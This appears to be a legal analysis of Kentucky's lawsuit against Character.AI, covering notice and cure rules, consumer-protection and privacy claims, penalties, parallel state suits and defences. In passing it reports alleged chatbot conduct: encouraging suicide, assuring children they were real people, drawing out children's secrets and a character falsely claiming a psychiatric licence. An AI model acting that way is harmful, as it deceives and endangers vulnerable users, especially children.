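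Because of the word "continued," a company owes no damages for a violation it cures within the 30 days, even if the violation had lasted for months. If a company does not cure, the damages depend on how a court counts violations, which the Act does not explain. For example, if a company still held 200 messages from each of 100 known children after the cure period, a court could award up to $750,000 by counting one violation per child, or up to $150 million by counting one per message.

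The cure period is permanent, as the Northern Kentucky Tribune's *Navigating the Kentucky Consumer Data Protection Act* points out. Some states' privacy laws gave companies a right to cure only for the first year or two.

### Did the company get notice?

If Coleman had sent a notice on 1 January 2026, the day the Act took effect, he could have sued from 31 January. To sue on 8 January, he needed to send it by 9 December 2025.

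The state does not mention a cure notice in the public complaint, and no such letter has become public. Character.AI knew about the investigation, because it had handed over documents and held months of talks with the state, but talks do not meet the requirement for a written notice that names specific provisions. The state may have sent a cure notice privately, but it would then have had good reason to mention it in the complaint, to answer an obvious defence.

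A letter sent in December might not have counted as notice anyway. The Kentucky General Assembly (2024) gave the whole Act, including the notice rule, a start date of 1 January 2026. A notice must allege that someone has violated or is violating the Act, and the attorney general could not truthfully allege that before the Act took effect. Lawmakers did consider future violations, because they let him demand documents from a company "about to engage in" one, but they left those words out of the notice rule.

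The state's best answer would be that a company that received a letter in early December had a full 30 days to change its practices before the suit, and that a second letter in January would only have repeated the first. A judge might accept this, because KRS 446.080 requires courts to read statutes liberally. But the cure period is for correcting violations, and there was no violation in December because the law had not yet taken effect.

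### The wording of Count III

The state's lawyers seem to have drafted Count III, subtitled "Declaratory and Prospective Relief", before the Act took effect, which would explain its future tense. According to the complaint's footnotes, they last visited many of the cited web pages in November 2025, though they visited a few in January. In a motion filed the same day as the complaint, the Kentucky Attorney General used the present tense, calling the same data processing "violative of" the Act.

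Count III asks only for a declaration and an injunction (a court order to do something or stop doing it). The lack of a request for money is consistent with the timing. No company could owe damages for a "continued" violation on 8 January, because no cure period under the Act could have started and finished by then. The lawyers may also have left out damages to try to avoid the notice rule, but they have not publicly explained their choice.

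The complaint's final list of requests omits the Data Protection Act, but this is a smaller problem than the missing notice. The state also requests "any other relief" to which it is entitled, and Kentucky's civil rules generally let a judge grant a remedy that a party is entitled to but did not list.

### Does the notice rule cover a suit for an injunction?

Character.AI can argue that the attorney general must give notice before every suit under the Act, whatever remedy he seeks. KRS 367.3627 says he "shall" give notice before "any action for violation" of the Act. The next sentence uses the narrower phrase "action for damages", so lawmakers could have limited the notice rule to damages too. In its guidance for consumers, the Kentucky Attorney General's office also says that it notifies the company, gives it 30 days to cure the violation, and can sue if the company fails to do so.

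The state can argue that it needs to give notice only when it seeks damages. Notice gives a company the chance to cure a violation, and a cure protects the company only from a suit for damages. Other parts of the section suggest that the attorney general can seek other remedies. One subsection lets him enforce the Act by "bringing an action", without mentioning damages, and another refers to "any other relief ordered by the court". The Kentucky Attorney General's *Office of Data Privacy*, a web page about the unit that enforces the Act, lists injunctions among the remedies the unit may seek.

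Kentucky copied much of Virginia's law, so the table compares Kentucky's section with the Code of Virginia's *Enforcement; civil penalty; expenses* (2021).

| Point | Virginia | Kentucky |
|---|---|---|
| When the attorney general must give notice | Before "any action" | Before "any action for violation" |
| What a cure prevents | Any action | An action for damages |
| Remedies named | An injunction and civil penalties | Damages |
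| Maximum amount | $7,500 for each violation | $7,500 for each continued violation |

Kentucky's lawmakers narrowed the effect of a cure by specifying that it prevents an action "for damages", which suggests that a company can correct a violation and still face a suit for an injunction. They also dropped Virginia's reference to injunctions, so Character.AI could argue that Kentucky courts cannot grant one under this Act. That argument is weak because lawmakers would have had no reason to specify "for damages" if damages were the only remedy.

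But none of this removes the duty to give notice first. A failed 2023 bill in the Kentucky General Assembly, an earlier attempt at the same privacy law, also said that a cure would prevent an "action for damages". It would have let consumers sue for an injunction, but only if the attorney general had notified the company and it had failed to cure within 30 days. Notice therefore had a purpose under the bill even when nobody could win damages. A failed bill is weak evidence of what the 2024 Act means, but this one makes the state's argument less convincing.

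On the most natural reading, Coleman needed to wait, because the attorney general must give notice before any suit over a violation. On that reading, correcting the violation after notice prevents only a suit for damages. Notice is still useful when the state wants an injunction, because a company that corrects the problem may make a court order unnecessary.

### Is the claim about a violation or a prediction?

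The state could also try to avoid the notice rule by arguing that Count III is not an action "for violation", because it asks Judge Shepherd to rule only on the company's future conduct. A notice has to identify past or present violations, so the state could not have sent one about a violation that had not happened.

Character.AI could respond that the claim is not ripe, meaning that the dispute is not yet real and immediate enough for a court to decide. Kentucky's law on declaratory judgments requires an "actual controversy". The company could say that it had ended open-ended chat for minors in November 2025, and that the state was asking a judge to guess whether it would break a new law. It could also point out that the older Consumer Protection Act expressly lets the attorney general sue a company that "is about to use" an unlawful practice, while the Data Protection Act has no such wording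 for lawsuits.

The state would probably reply that the dispute was real on 8 January because the Act was in force, children could still get in with false birthdates, and the company still held minors' old chats. The state could dismiss the future tense as a drafting slip and point out that Count III also calls the data processing "ongoing". This is a good answer on ripeness if the state can support those facts.

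If the company was already violating the Act on 8 January, Count III is an action for violation, and the attorney general had to give 30 days' notice before suing. The state could argue instead that a violation was imminent but had not yet occurred, since courts can sometimes act to prevent a harm. But that argument is hard to reconcile with the state's own allegation that the processing was ongoing.

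### What a missing notice would cost the state

If Judge Shepherd found that the state should have given notice, he could dismiss Count III without deciding whether the company had mishandled children's data. The state could then send a notice, wait 30 days and refile the claim. The judge might instead pause the claim for 30 days, which would avoid a second filing but would weaken the rule that notice comes before a suit.

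The state could also have sent a notice soon after it sued and asked to amend its complaint once the cure period ended. The amended complaint could have included violations that continued into February and a request for damages. There is no public sign that the state did this.

A proper notice would help the company more than a delay alone. The company would learn which provisions the state had in mind, something Count III leaves vague, and would have a month to avoid damages by deleting children's chats or getting parents' consent.

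### How lawyers and other states have treated cure periods

Before the bill became law, the law firm Fisher Phillips called the 30-day cure period a "safe harbor" in *Kentucky close to passing consumer privacy law* and expected companies to have that time "before legal action is taken". After Coleman sued, Troutman Pepper Locke also wrote that he had to give notice before "any action", and noted that the complaint did not specifically address the right to cure. The firm did not argue that Count III was invalid or consider whether requesting only an injunction changes the rule.

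Texas and Utah both gave notice before their first suits under similar laws. Texas sued the insurer Allstate and several subsidiaries, including the Arity companies, over driving data collected through phone apps. It notified them on 29 November 2024 and sued 45 days later, on 13 January 2025, according to the law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka. The privacy-law blog Byte Back reported that Texas stated in its complaint that it had given notice and that the Arity companies had not cured the violation.

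The Texas case has not produced a ruling on cure periods. In April 2025, a trial judge found that Allstate and one subsidiary, Arity 875, had too little connection with Texas for the state to sue them there, according to Bloomberg Law's *Allstate Ends Texas Data Collection Claims in Latest Paxton Blow* (2025). Texas appealed, and the Texas Attorney General's court filing *State of Texas v. Arity 875, LLC* (2025) shows that the appeal was still open that December.

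Utah's case is closer to Kentucky's because it includes claims about My AI, a chatbot made by Snapchat's owner, Snap. Utah's attorney general wrote to Snap on 22 May 2025. On 20 June, Snap asked the US District Court for the District of Utah to stop the state from suing, and Judge Jill Parrish refused three days later. In her *Memorandum Decision and Order Denying Ex Parte Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025), she treated 21 June as the earliest day Utah could sue under its privacy law and called the month before it a "safe harbor". She criticised Snap for waiting until the last day of that month to come to court.

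Parrish was describing the background to Snap's request, and nobody had asked her to decide what the notice rule meant. Her remarks still help Character.AI because she assumed the state had to wait. They also show that a company can use the notice period to take its objections to court, which is useful whether the state seeks damages or an injunction.

Utah sued on 30 June, and the Utah Department of Commerce (2025) described the suit as the first under that law. The state alleged that Snap "did not cure any of the violations" after the May letter, according to the Daily Herald's *Utah sues Snapchat claiming its features keep kids addicted*. In March 2026, Parrish dismissed Snap's federal challenge to avoid interfering with the state-court case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Utah Wins Dismissal of Snapchat Suit Over Age-Check Enforcement* (2026).

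Coleman does not appear to have brought another suit under the Data Protection Act since January. In June 2026, he sued the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket and the online casino company VGW under consumer-protection and gambling laws, according to Law360's *Kentucky AG Says Kalshi And Polymarket Offerings Are Illegal*. His office may have enforced the Act without suing, because a company that cures a violation after receiving notice may never appear in court records.

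## Why does most of the case rest on older Kentucky law?

Coleman can sue under the Consumer Protection Act without first giving a company 30 days to correct its conduct. He also does not have to show that the company holds 100,000 Kentuckians' data or knew a particular user was under 13. Kentucky passed the act in 1972, so the state can use it to challenge everything Character.AI has done since its website opened in September 2022. Kentucky generally allows five years to sue over a liability created by statute, and Coleman sued less than three and a half years after the launch.

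Counts I and II both rest on the Act's central prohibition, KRS 367.170 (Kentucky Revised Statutes, *Unlawful acts*, 2023). Count I is mostly about deception and Count II about unfairness, and the state has to prove these in different ways.

### What makes a practice deceptive?

In Count I, the state contrasts the company's promises with chats in which characters allegedly encouraged suicide. The Kentucky Attorney General quotes a company web page from early 2024, which said the product "should never produce responses that are likely to harm users or others". The company also promised not to allow content that "glorifies self-harm". The state then lists things the company never told Kentuckians, including that its chatbots would assure children they were real people.

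Some of the promises are too vague to help the state much. In October 2025, chief executive Karandeep Anand said the company needed to keep building "the safest AI platform on the planet", and Character.AI can defend that as an ambition. A promise not to allow content that glorifies self-harm is more specific, and the state can check it against the chat logs.

Kentucky's courts have made deception fairly easy to prove. In *American National University of Kentucky, Inc. v. Commonwealth of Kentucky* (Maze, 2019), the state's Court of Appeals upheld most of a ruling against a private career college. The college had advertised an employment rate without explaining that the rate included graduates working outside their field. The attorney general did not have to prove that the college meant to deceive anyone or that the figure had deceived anyone. He only had to show that his claims were more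 likely true than not, the ordinary standard in civil cases.

The college added an explanation to its website in February 2011. The trial judge found that the page still broke the law, but no longer wilfully, and imposed no penalty for the period after the change. Character.AI's stronger disclaimers from December 2024 might likewise reduce its penalties without making its promises lawful.

The ruling also helps the state argue that Character.AI deceived users by not telling them it trained its model on their conversations, because the college's figure misled people by omission. But the attorney general in that case could point to a number on a web page, while Kentucky's complaint quotes no company statement about data that was misleading because it left out the training.

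The state's suit against TikTok is the nearest guide to how a Kentucky judge might treat these claims. Coleman filed it in October 2024 over features that allegedly keep children on the app. Judge Kathryn Gabhart of the Scott Circuit Court refused to dismiss the case on 20 February 2026 (*Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Tik Tok, Inc*). She let the deception claim proceed because the state had identified specific public statements, explained why they were misleading, and cited internal documents to show that TikTok knew. She also declined to apply the stricter pleading rule that Kentucky uses for fraud.

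The safety claims against Character.AI follow the same pattern and would probably survive a similar motion. No such statements or documents support the claims about hidden training, so those claims would depend on Gabhart's more general rule that a judge should dismiss a claim only if the state could not win on any facts it might prove. Her order does not bind Judge Shepherd because their courts are at the same level. She also had to assume the state's allegations were true, so TikTok may still win.

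### When is it unfair to collect a child's secrets?

The company could lose Count II even if it never made a false promise, because the state argues that collecting children's disclosures is unfair in itself. If the eleven-year-old in Louisville had claimed to be 19, the company could answer Count III by saying it did not know she was a child. That defense is weaker against Count II, because the state can argue that it was unfair to offer characters from *Paw Patrol* and then accept any birthdate a user typed. The state can make the same argument about a fifteen-year-old, whom the Data Protection Act treats as an adult.

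The Consumer Protection Act does set one demanding condition, because KRS 367.170 defines "unfair" as "unconscionable", which lawyers usually reserve for conduct so oppressive or one-sided that a court should not tolerate it. The state uses that word in paragraph 134, but in paragraph 133 it relies on language from federal consumer law. There it calls the conduct "immoral, unethical, oppressive, and unscrupulous", a phrase from an older federal test, and alleges a substantial injury that the benefits do not outweigh, which is part of the current test.

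The state has a good argument that training on the girl's messages was unconscionable. She was too young to understand what she was giving away, a character designed to seem like a friend encouraged her to confide, and nobody told her that the company might use her words to build its product. Merely storing the messages is easier to defend, because the chatbot needs the chat log to refer back to earlier conversations. The company could add that many online services keep their users' messages.

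Gabhart took one paragraph to let the unfairness claim against TikTok proceed. The state had alleged that TikTok designed its app to exploit young users' "developmental vulnerabilities", a phrase it also uses against Character.AI. She concluded that this allegation met the statutory definition of unfairness, citing substantial injury and a lack of offsetting benefits. She did not discuss what "unconscionable" requires, so Character.AI could ask Judge Shepherd to apply a stricter test.

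Gabhart's order also gives less support to the data claim than to the design claim. Kentucky alleged that TikTok collected users' locations and records of what they watched, but she relied on this only in deciding that a Kentucky court had jurisdiction over the company. The injury she accepted came from the app's design. She did not decide whether a company injures a child simply by keeping and using what the child tells it.

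Kentucky could try to connect the two by showing that training on children's conversations made the chatbots harder to leave. The injury would then be the same kind that Gabhart accepted. But the state would have to prove that the training happened and had that effect.

### How does the number of violations affect the penalty?

A court can impose a penalty of up to $2,000 for each wilful violation of KRS 367.170. In Maze, the court approved a definition of "wilful" that includes "inexcusable carelessness" as well as deliberate wrongdoing, so the state could seek penalties if the company carelessly ignored an obvious risk to children.

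The total penalty depends mainly on what counts as one violation. Suppose the company wilfully made one false safety promise and left it online for 1,000 days, during which 3,000 Kentucky minors had 100 conversations each on the app. The table shows the maximum penalty under four ways of counting, and what the company would pay at $20 per violation, the rate the trial judge chose for the college.

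| What counts as one violation | Violations | At $2,000 each | At $20 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| The promise | 1 | $2,000 | $20 |
| Each day the promise stayed online | 1,000 | $2 million | $20,000 |
| Each child | 3,000 | $6 million | $60,000 |
| Each conversation | 300,000 | $600 million | $6 million |

The Court of Appeals has rejected calculating the penalty by the day. The college's trial judge had penalized it for each of the 1,148 days the unexplained figure stayed online, for a total of $22,960. The appeals court sent the case back for a new penalty because KRS 367.170's penalty clause does not mention days. Lawmakers had written daily penalties into other provisions when they wanted them, such as the penalty of up to $200 a day for violating KRS 367.175, the state's antitrust provision.

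That ruling does not clearly prevent a court from counting each conversation as a separate violation. A misleading figure that stays on a web page is one statement, but a chatbot writes something new in every conversation. The attorney general in the college case had cited decisions from other states in which courts imposed a penalty for each time a misleading advertisement appeared in a newspaper or on television, and a harmful conversation is more like a new broadcast than an old web page. The same reasoning would make it hard to count each day that the company stored a child's messages, because storage continues without any new act.

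Character.AI could reply that the penalty is for using an unlawful "method, act, or practice", and that its policy of accepting unchecked birthdates is a single practice. The penalty would then be $2,000 for a policy that affected thousands of children, a trivial amount for a company of its size. Counting one violation per child would be a plausible middle course for Count II, since the company allegedly took advantage of individual children. A judge could still set the penalty well below the maximum.

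A company that breaches an injunction issued under the Consumer Protection Act can owe more, up to $25,000 per violation, under the Kentucky Revised Statutes' *Penalties* (2025). If Judge Shepherd ordered Character.AI to stop collecting young children's messages without parental consent, and it then collected messages from 40 more children without that consent, it could owe up to $1 million at one violation per child. The state also asks for restitution in Counts I and II, though its final list of requests mentions only the surrender of the company's gains.

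### Can the state enforce the new law through the old one?

In paragraph 127, part of Count I, the state argues that the company's conduct was unfair because it violated Kentucky's public policy "as reflected in state and federal law". It names the statutes in Counts III and IV as examples, so the Data Protection Act is both the law that the company allegedly breaks in Count III and evidence in Count I of what Kentucky considers unacceptable.

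The state could lose Count III for lack of notice and still rely on the Data Protection Act in Count I. Character.AI would object that this would make the 30-day cure period pointless. If every breach of the new law were also an unfair practice, the attorney general could skip the notice, sue under the old law and ask for penalties immediately.

The Data Protection Act's enforcement section does not expressly settle the point. It gives the attorney general "exclusive authority" over violations, but Coleman holds that office and is bringing Count I himself. Another subsection bars anyone from basing a private lawsuit over a violation on the Act "or any other law," so parents cannot use the Consumer Protection Act to enforce the new law themselves. Lawmakers evidently considered that people might try to enforce the Act through other laws, and they barred only private plaintiffs from doing so.

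Other sections of the same chapter show that lawmakers could have been clearer in either direction:

- **An express link.** Under the Kentucky Revised Statutes' *Applicability of remedies of Consumer Protection Act* (2025), any violation of three neighbouring sections is automatically an unfair and deceptive practice under KRS 367.170. The Kentucky General Assembly used similar wording for violations of KRS 367.632.
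- **An express limit.** The Kentucky Revised Statutes' *Exclusive penalties for violation of KRS 367.374* (2025) sets the fines for price gouging in an emergency and rules out any additional civil fines under the chapter.

The Data Protection Act has no clause that expressly makes a breach an unfair practice, and none that expressly limits the Act's use in unfair-practice cases. A breach should therefore not automatically count as an unfair practice, but a judge has no clear reason to ignore the Act when deciding whether the same conduct was unconscionable. The most sensible reading is that the state may use the Act as evidence of public policy but must still prove everything that KRS 367.170 requires. The cure period would still have some value under this reading, because it would be hard to call a company's conduct unconscionable if the company promptly fixed a technical breach.

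Even as evidence, the Data Protection Act shows little about Kentucky's policy when the app opened in 2022, because lawmakers passed it in 2024. Character.AI could also argue that collecting a fifteen-year-old's messages without asking her parents is consistent with the state's policy, because the act requires parental consent only for children known to be under 13.

COPPA may be more useful to the state. Paragraph 127 refers to federal law, and in paragraph 49 the state says it may cite federal statutes as standards without suing under them. COPPA has been in force for as long as the app has existed. If the state could show that part of Character.AI was directed to children, it would have evidence of a long-standing policy against collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent, whether or not the company knew their ages.

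### Do the privacy laws in Count IV fit?

In Count IV, the Kentucky Attorney General combines two statutes and two sections of the Kentucky Constitution in five short paragraphs. None of these provisions fits the alleged facts well.

KRS 365.732 is a data-breach law. It requires a business to notify Kentuckians when an unauthorised person obtains certain unencrypted information about them, such as a name together with a Social Security or bank account number. A stolen chat about a divorce would not normally qualify. The state would need to identify a breach and show that it exposed information the law covers and that the company failed to notify the people affected. But the state alleges only that the company lacked "sufficient security controls".

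KRS 365.734 protects students' data held by cloud computing providers, meaning companies whose online services are designed and marketed for schools. A company that runs a school's homework platform would be covered, but a chatbot app would not be covered just because students use it at home. The state calls Character.AI's duties "obligations imposed on cloud service providers", but it does not allege that the company sold its app to a Kentucky school or that pupils used it for school.

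The student-data law would be an awkward basis for the training claim even if it applied. It lets a provider process student data without a parent's permission to improve and develop its own service, but bans uses such as advertising. Character.AI could argue that fine-tuning counts as improving its service.

The constitutional claims face a more basic problem because they rely on sections that limit what the government may do. Section 1 lists Kentuckians' fundamental rights, including life and liberty, and section 10 protects them from unreasonable searches and seizures. To use either against a private company, the state would normally have to show that the company was acting for or with the government, and it does not allege this. The state cites *Kentucky New Era v. City of Hopkinsville*, a 2013 Kentucky Supreme Court decision, as recognising citizens' privacy rights. That case was about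 whether a city could remove personal details from police records before giving them to a newspaper. It supports the general idea that Kentuckians have a privacy interest in such details but does not create a duty for app companies.

In paragraph 142, the state adds that "prudent designers" would have foreseen the dangers. This is the language of a negligence claim, and none of the four provisions depends on it. The state also asks for civil penalties under Count IV without identifying a clause that authorises them. Judge Shepherd could dismiss this count and leave the state's main case intact, though paragraph 127 would lose some support.

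### Unjust enrichment

For Count V, Kentucky courts generally require that the plaintiff gave the defendant a benefit, that the defendant knowingly accepted it, and that keeping it without paying would be unfair. The state says Kentuckians provided subscription fees, an audience and sensitive data.

The fees are simple to calculate, at $119.88 a year for each subscriber, but the value of one child's conversations to a model trained on millions is much harder to estimate. The company can also object that its users, not the state, provided these benefits. Coleman relies on his power to sue on Kentuckians' behalf. The count adds little, however, if he wins restitution under the Consumer Protection Act.

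### How have other states sued over chatbots?

In Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026), O'Melveny lawyers described Kentucky's complaint as a template other states could adapt under their own consumer-protection and privacy laws. They noted that the private law firm helping Kentucky had also helped lead litigation over opioids and social media addiction. Since then, states have mostly copied the consumer-protection part of the complaint.

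Pennsylvania's suit against Character.AI, filed on 1 May 2026, is much narrower. In the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2026), the state medical board brings a single claim under a law against practising medicine without a licence. An investigator opened a free account and told "Emilie", a character described as a doctor of psychiatry, that he felt sad, empty and tired. Emilie mentioned depression, claimed to have a Pennsylvania licence and gave an invalid licence number. The board asks only for an order to stop the conduct, and the law does not require it to show that anyone was harmed.

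Pennsylvania's investigator could gather his evidence by chatting with the app, but that would not have shown him whether the company later trained a model on what he said about feeling depressed. This helps explain why states sue more often over what chatbots write than over what companies do with the chat logs.

Florida's suit against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is closer to Kentucky's Count II. Florida alleges that the company collected data from children under 13 without verifiable parental consent, according to State AG Report's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. The ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* lists claims under the state's consumer law, along with negligence and strict liability. Florida also wants the court to stop OpenAI from processing minors' data without notice, parental consent and a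 chance to opt out, according to *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* by EPIC, a privacy advocacy group. Florida is therefore using older kinds of claim to seek privacy protections much like those in a modern data law.

At least eight more states sued OpenAI in October 2026, all under consumer-protection laws, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from sharing it with their parents. Kentucky similarly alleges that Character.AI's characters draw out children's secrets. Fortune does not report any claim under a comprehensive privacy law (a general law on personal data, like Kentucky's), although Iowa, Montana and Nebraska had such laws when they sued. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will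 keep improving them.

Consumer-protection suits have also produced results. In August 2026, Meta settled claims by nearly every state by agreeing to pay $18 billion and strengthen child safety on Facebook and Instagram. No state has won anything comparable under a comprehensive privacy law.

Texas began with privacy law. In December 2024, its attorney general, Ken Paxton, opened an inquiry into Character.AI and other companies under the state's comprehensive privacy law and a separate law on children's online services. By August 2025, he was accusing Character.AI and Meta of misleading children with mental-health claims, according to the headline of a news report that Kentucky cites. That accusation is of deception rather than a privacy violation. Texas had not sued Character.AI by mid-October 2026.

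| Suit | Main legal basis | Comprehensive privacy law? |
|---|---|---|
| Utah against Snap, June 2025 | Consumer and privacy law | Yes |
| Kentucky against Character.AI, January 2026 | Consumer law | Yes, in Count III |
| Pennsylvania against Character.AI, May 2026 | Medical licensing law | No |
| Florida against OpenAI, June 2026 | Consumer law, negligence and product liability | None reported |
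| Eight states against OpenAI, October 2026 | Consumer law | None reported |

Utah's suit covered the whole of Snapchat, not just its chatbot, so Kentucky appears to be the first state to use such a law against a company whose main product is a chatbot.

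## How far has the case got, and what could stop it?

Eleven months after Coleman sued, there is no public sign of a ruling on any of the five counts. News coverage up to early December 2026 mentions no answer from the company or its founders, no motion to dismiss and no move to federal court. Reporters often ignore routine filings in state trial courts, so some of these may be in the clerk's file in Frankfort.

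### From the summonses to the unsealing

On 8 January, the clerk issued summonses to the company, Shazeer and De Freitas. Each had 20 days from delivery to respond in writing or risk losing by default. The Kentucky Attorney General requested three methods of service on the company and used Kentucky's Secretary of State as one way of serving the founders, who live in California. The published summonses do not show a delivery date, and the sides in a large case often agree on a longer deadline.

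The same day, the state asked Judge Shepherd to seal the full complaint "conditionally". Its lawyers acknowledged that Kentucky courts presume the public may see court records, and said they would ask the company to accept a less-redacted version. Coleman filed the full text in October, according to Horwitz, who did not say whether the company had agreed to this or the judge had ordered it.

The table lists the main public steps. The last three rows draw on the Illinois Attorney General's announcement and two company notices, the *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* and *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026).

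| Date in 2026 | Court | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 8 January | Franklin Circuit Court | Coleman sues and asks to seal the full complaint |
| 7 October | Franklin Circuit Court | Coleman files the unredacted complaint |
| 12 October | Delaware bankruptcy court | The company files for bankruptcy |
| 14 October | Delaware bankruptcy court | Kentucky and 39 other attorneys general reserve the right to object to a sale |
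| 4 November | Delaware bankruptcy court | The court approves rules for an auction |
| 2 December | Delaware bankruptcy court | The company announces the winning bidders |

In its January statement to The Record, the company defended its safety record but made no legal arguments. The arguments below therefore come from other lawsuits, mainly against Character.AI and TikTok, or from objections that Kentucky's lawyers anticipated in their complaint.

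### Why Kentucky disclaims federal law

A defendant can move a case from state to federal court ("removal") if the plaintiff could have filed it there originally. The defendant normally has 30 days after being served to do so. Kentucky tries to prevent removal in paragraphs 47 to 49 of its complaint.

Character.AI can't move the case to federal court by arguing that the parties are citizens of different states, as out-of-state companies often do, because a state is not a citizen of any state. In 2014, in *Mississippi ex rel. Hood v. AU Optronics*, the Supreme Court also refused to treat a state's suit on behalf of its residents as a "mass action", a type of case that companies can move to federal court. Character.AI would therefore have to show that Kentucky's claims depend on federal law.

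Kentucky says its claims do not arise under federal law. It disclaims every federal claim and remedy, and says it refers to federal statutes only as standards for judging conduct under Kentucky law. It also argues that a federal defence, such as Section 230, would not justify moving the case to federal court. That is correct, because courts look at the plaintiff's claims and generally ignore the defences when deciding whether a case can be moved.

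The state says in paragraph 47 that its allegations "do not turn on the necessary interpretation of federal law", but this disclaimer is less convincing for Count III, which takes its rule for known children from COPPA and cites that law in paragraph 137. Judge Shepherd would have to apply the federal rule to decide whether the parents of the eleven-year-old in Louisville had given valid consent.

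Under the Supreme Court's 2013 decision in *Gunn v. Minton*, a state claim that depends on interpreting federal law can be removed to federal court on that basis only if the federal issue is disputed, important to the federal system as a whole, and one a federal court can decide without upsetting the division of work between state and federal judges. A dispute over whether one company asked particular parents for permission would probably fail that test. The company would have a better chance if the dispute were about what "actual knowledge" means under COPPA, since the answer could affect services nationwide. If Count III, the four-paragraph privacy claim, did qualify, the company could move the whole suit to federal court, so that claim is the weakest point in the state's plan to keep the case in Frankfort's state court.

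In September 2026, a federal judge in Fort Pierce sent a similar suit, Florida's case against OpenAI, back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). The decision does not bind federal judges in Kentucky.

The usual 30-day deadline for moving the case to federal court has almost certainly passed. Federal law also lets parties move claims related to a bankruptcy, but not suits like Kentucky's, which a government brings to enforce its regulatory powers.

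### Section 230 and the chatbot's words

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. It is the main reason someone defamed in a Facebook comment can sue the commenter but not Facebook.

The state argues in paragraph 50 that a chatbot's reply is different from a stranger's comment because the company's own model generates it, and the company controls that model's architecture, training and safety filters. The state cites a 2025 *Harvard Law Review* article for the view that Section 230 is unlikely to protect such output. Justice Neil Gorsuch similarly suggested, at the Supreme Court's 2023 hearing of *Gonzalez v. Google*, that AI-written poetry goes beyond selecting or arranging other people's content.

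Character.AI could argue that users create many of its characters, so a user who writes the definition for a cruel boyfriend is to blame for what the character says. But Section 230 defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. The user and the company can therefore both be responsible when the company's model uses that definition to write the sentences a child reads.

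Character.AI did not raise Section 230 in its motion to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the case brought by Sewell Setzer's mother, so the court has not ruled on how that law applies to its chatbots. The company's lawyers seem to have preferred other defences.

Kentucky has defeated a Section 230 defence once, in its TikTok case. In the Scott Circuit Court's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2026), Judge Gabhart held that the state was challenging TikTok's own design and safety promises, not its users' videos. She found support in a November 2025 decision by Nevada's Supreme Court, also against TikTok. The ruling is of limited help against Character.AI, because Kentucky had expressly said it was not seeking to hold TikTok liable for what users posted. It cannot exclude the content of Character.AI's chats, since much of its complaint is about what the chatbots wrote.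 For that part of the case, it must also argue that the company is the author of the chatbots' words.

Authorship matters much less for the data claims. Count III does not treat the company as the publisher of the girl's message about her parents' divorce, even though the message is third-party information because she, not the company, wrote it. If the Data Protection Act requires a parent's consent, the company breaks it by keeping the message without that consent, whatever the message says. Section 230 is therefore a serious defence only to the claims about harmful chats, and it will probably fail there.

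### The First Amendment after *Garcia*

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects free speech, including people's right to hear what others say. Character.AI relied on it in *Garcia*, arguing that its chatbots' replies were speech and that holding the company liable for them would restrict what millions of users could hear.

On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal trial court in Orlando, Florida, let most of the mother's claims proceed. She agreed that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech. But she was not prepared to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that stage, because the company had not explained why words that a language model strings together should count. She let the product-liability claims continue only over defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks, and not over the ideas the chatbots expressed.

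That was a preliminary ruling by one trial judge, and no appeals court reviewed it before the case ended. Character.AI and Google settled with Setzer's mother in January 2026, the month Kentucky sued. The issue was still open that autumn. According to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, a woman whose husband died in a shooting at Florida State University was arguing in federal court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI from her lawsuit. She alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack.

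Kentucky has an easier task than these families in one respect, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial statements. The state can therefore challenge Character.AI's safety promises even if the chatbots' replies count as speech. Gabhart made this point about TikTok, but left open whether later evidence might show that the state was interfering with TikTok's editorial choices.

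The data claims raise a different free-speech argument. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that barred pharmacies from selling doctors' prescribing records for marketing and barred drug companies from using the records for marketing. The court treated creating and sharing information as speech. Character.AI could argue that training a model on conversations creates speech from information, so Kentucky would need a strong justification to forbid it.

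Kentucky has two good replies. First, Vermont singled out marketing and left researchers and others free to use the same records, whereas Kentucky's consent rule for children covers all processing by any company within the Act. Second, even if collecting data has some constitutional protection, the state may still regulate it for a good enough reason. An Illinois judge took this approach in 2021 in a case against Clearview AI, which had copied people's photographs from the internet to build a facial-recognition database. She accepted that the First Amendment applied but let the privacy claim proceed, because Illinois's consent rule served an important interest without restricting more speech than necessary.

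The company might object instead that a parental-consent rule keeps children from talking to the chatbots at all. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court rejected a California law that barred shops from selling violent video games to minors, even though parents could still buy the games for them. But Kentucky's rule does not depend on what a character says, and COPPA has required similar consent since 2000. The objection would be stronger against an order requiring parental consent for all minors' conversations because of their content.

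### Can a Kentucky court judge the founders?

A Kentucky court can hear a claim against a Californian only if the state's long-arm statute, KRS 454.210, covers the claim and federal due process allows it. The defendant's own dealings with Kentucky must be extensive enough that he should expect to be sued there.

The company would struggle to deny having dealings in Kentucky, since it registered and sold subscriptions there. Gabhart found jurisdiction over TikTok largely because it had allegedly made contracts with hundreds of thousands of Kentuckians. But all the defendants in the TikTok case were companies, so the Scott Circuit Court did not have to decide when an app's founders must answer for it personally.

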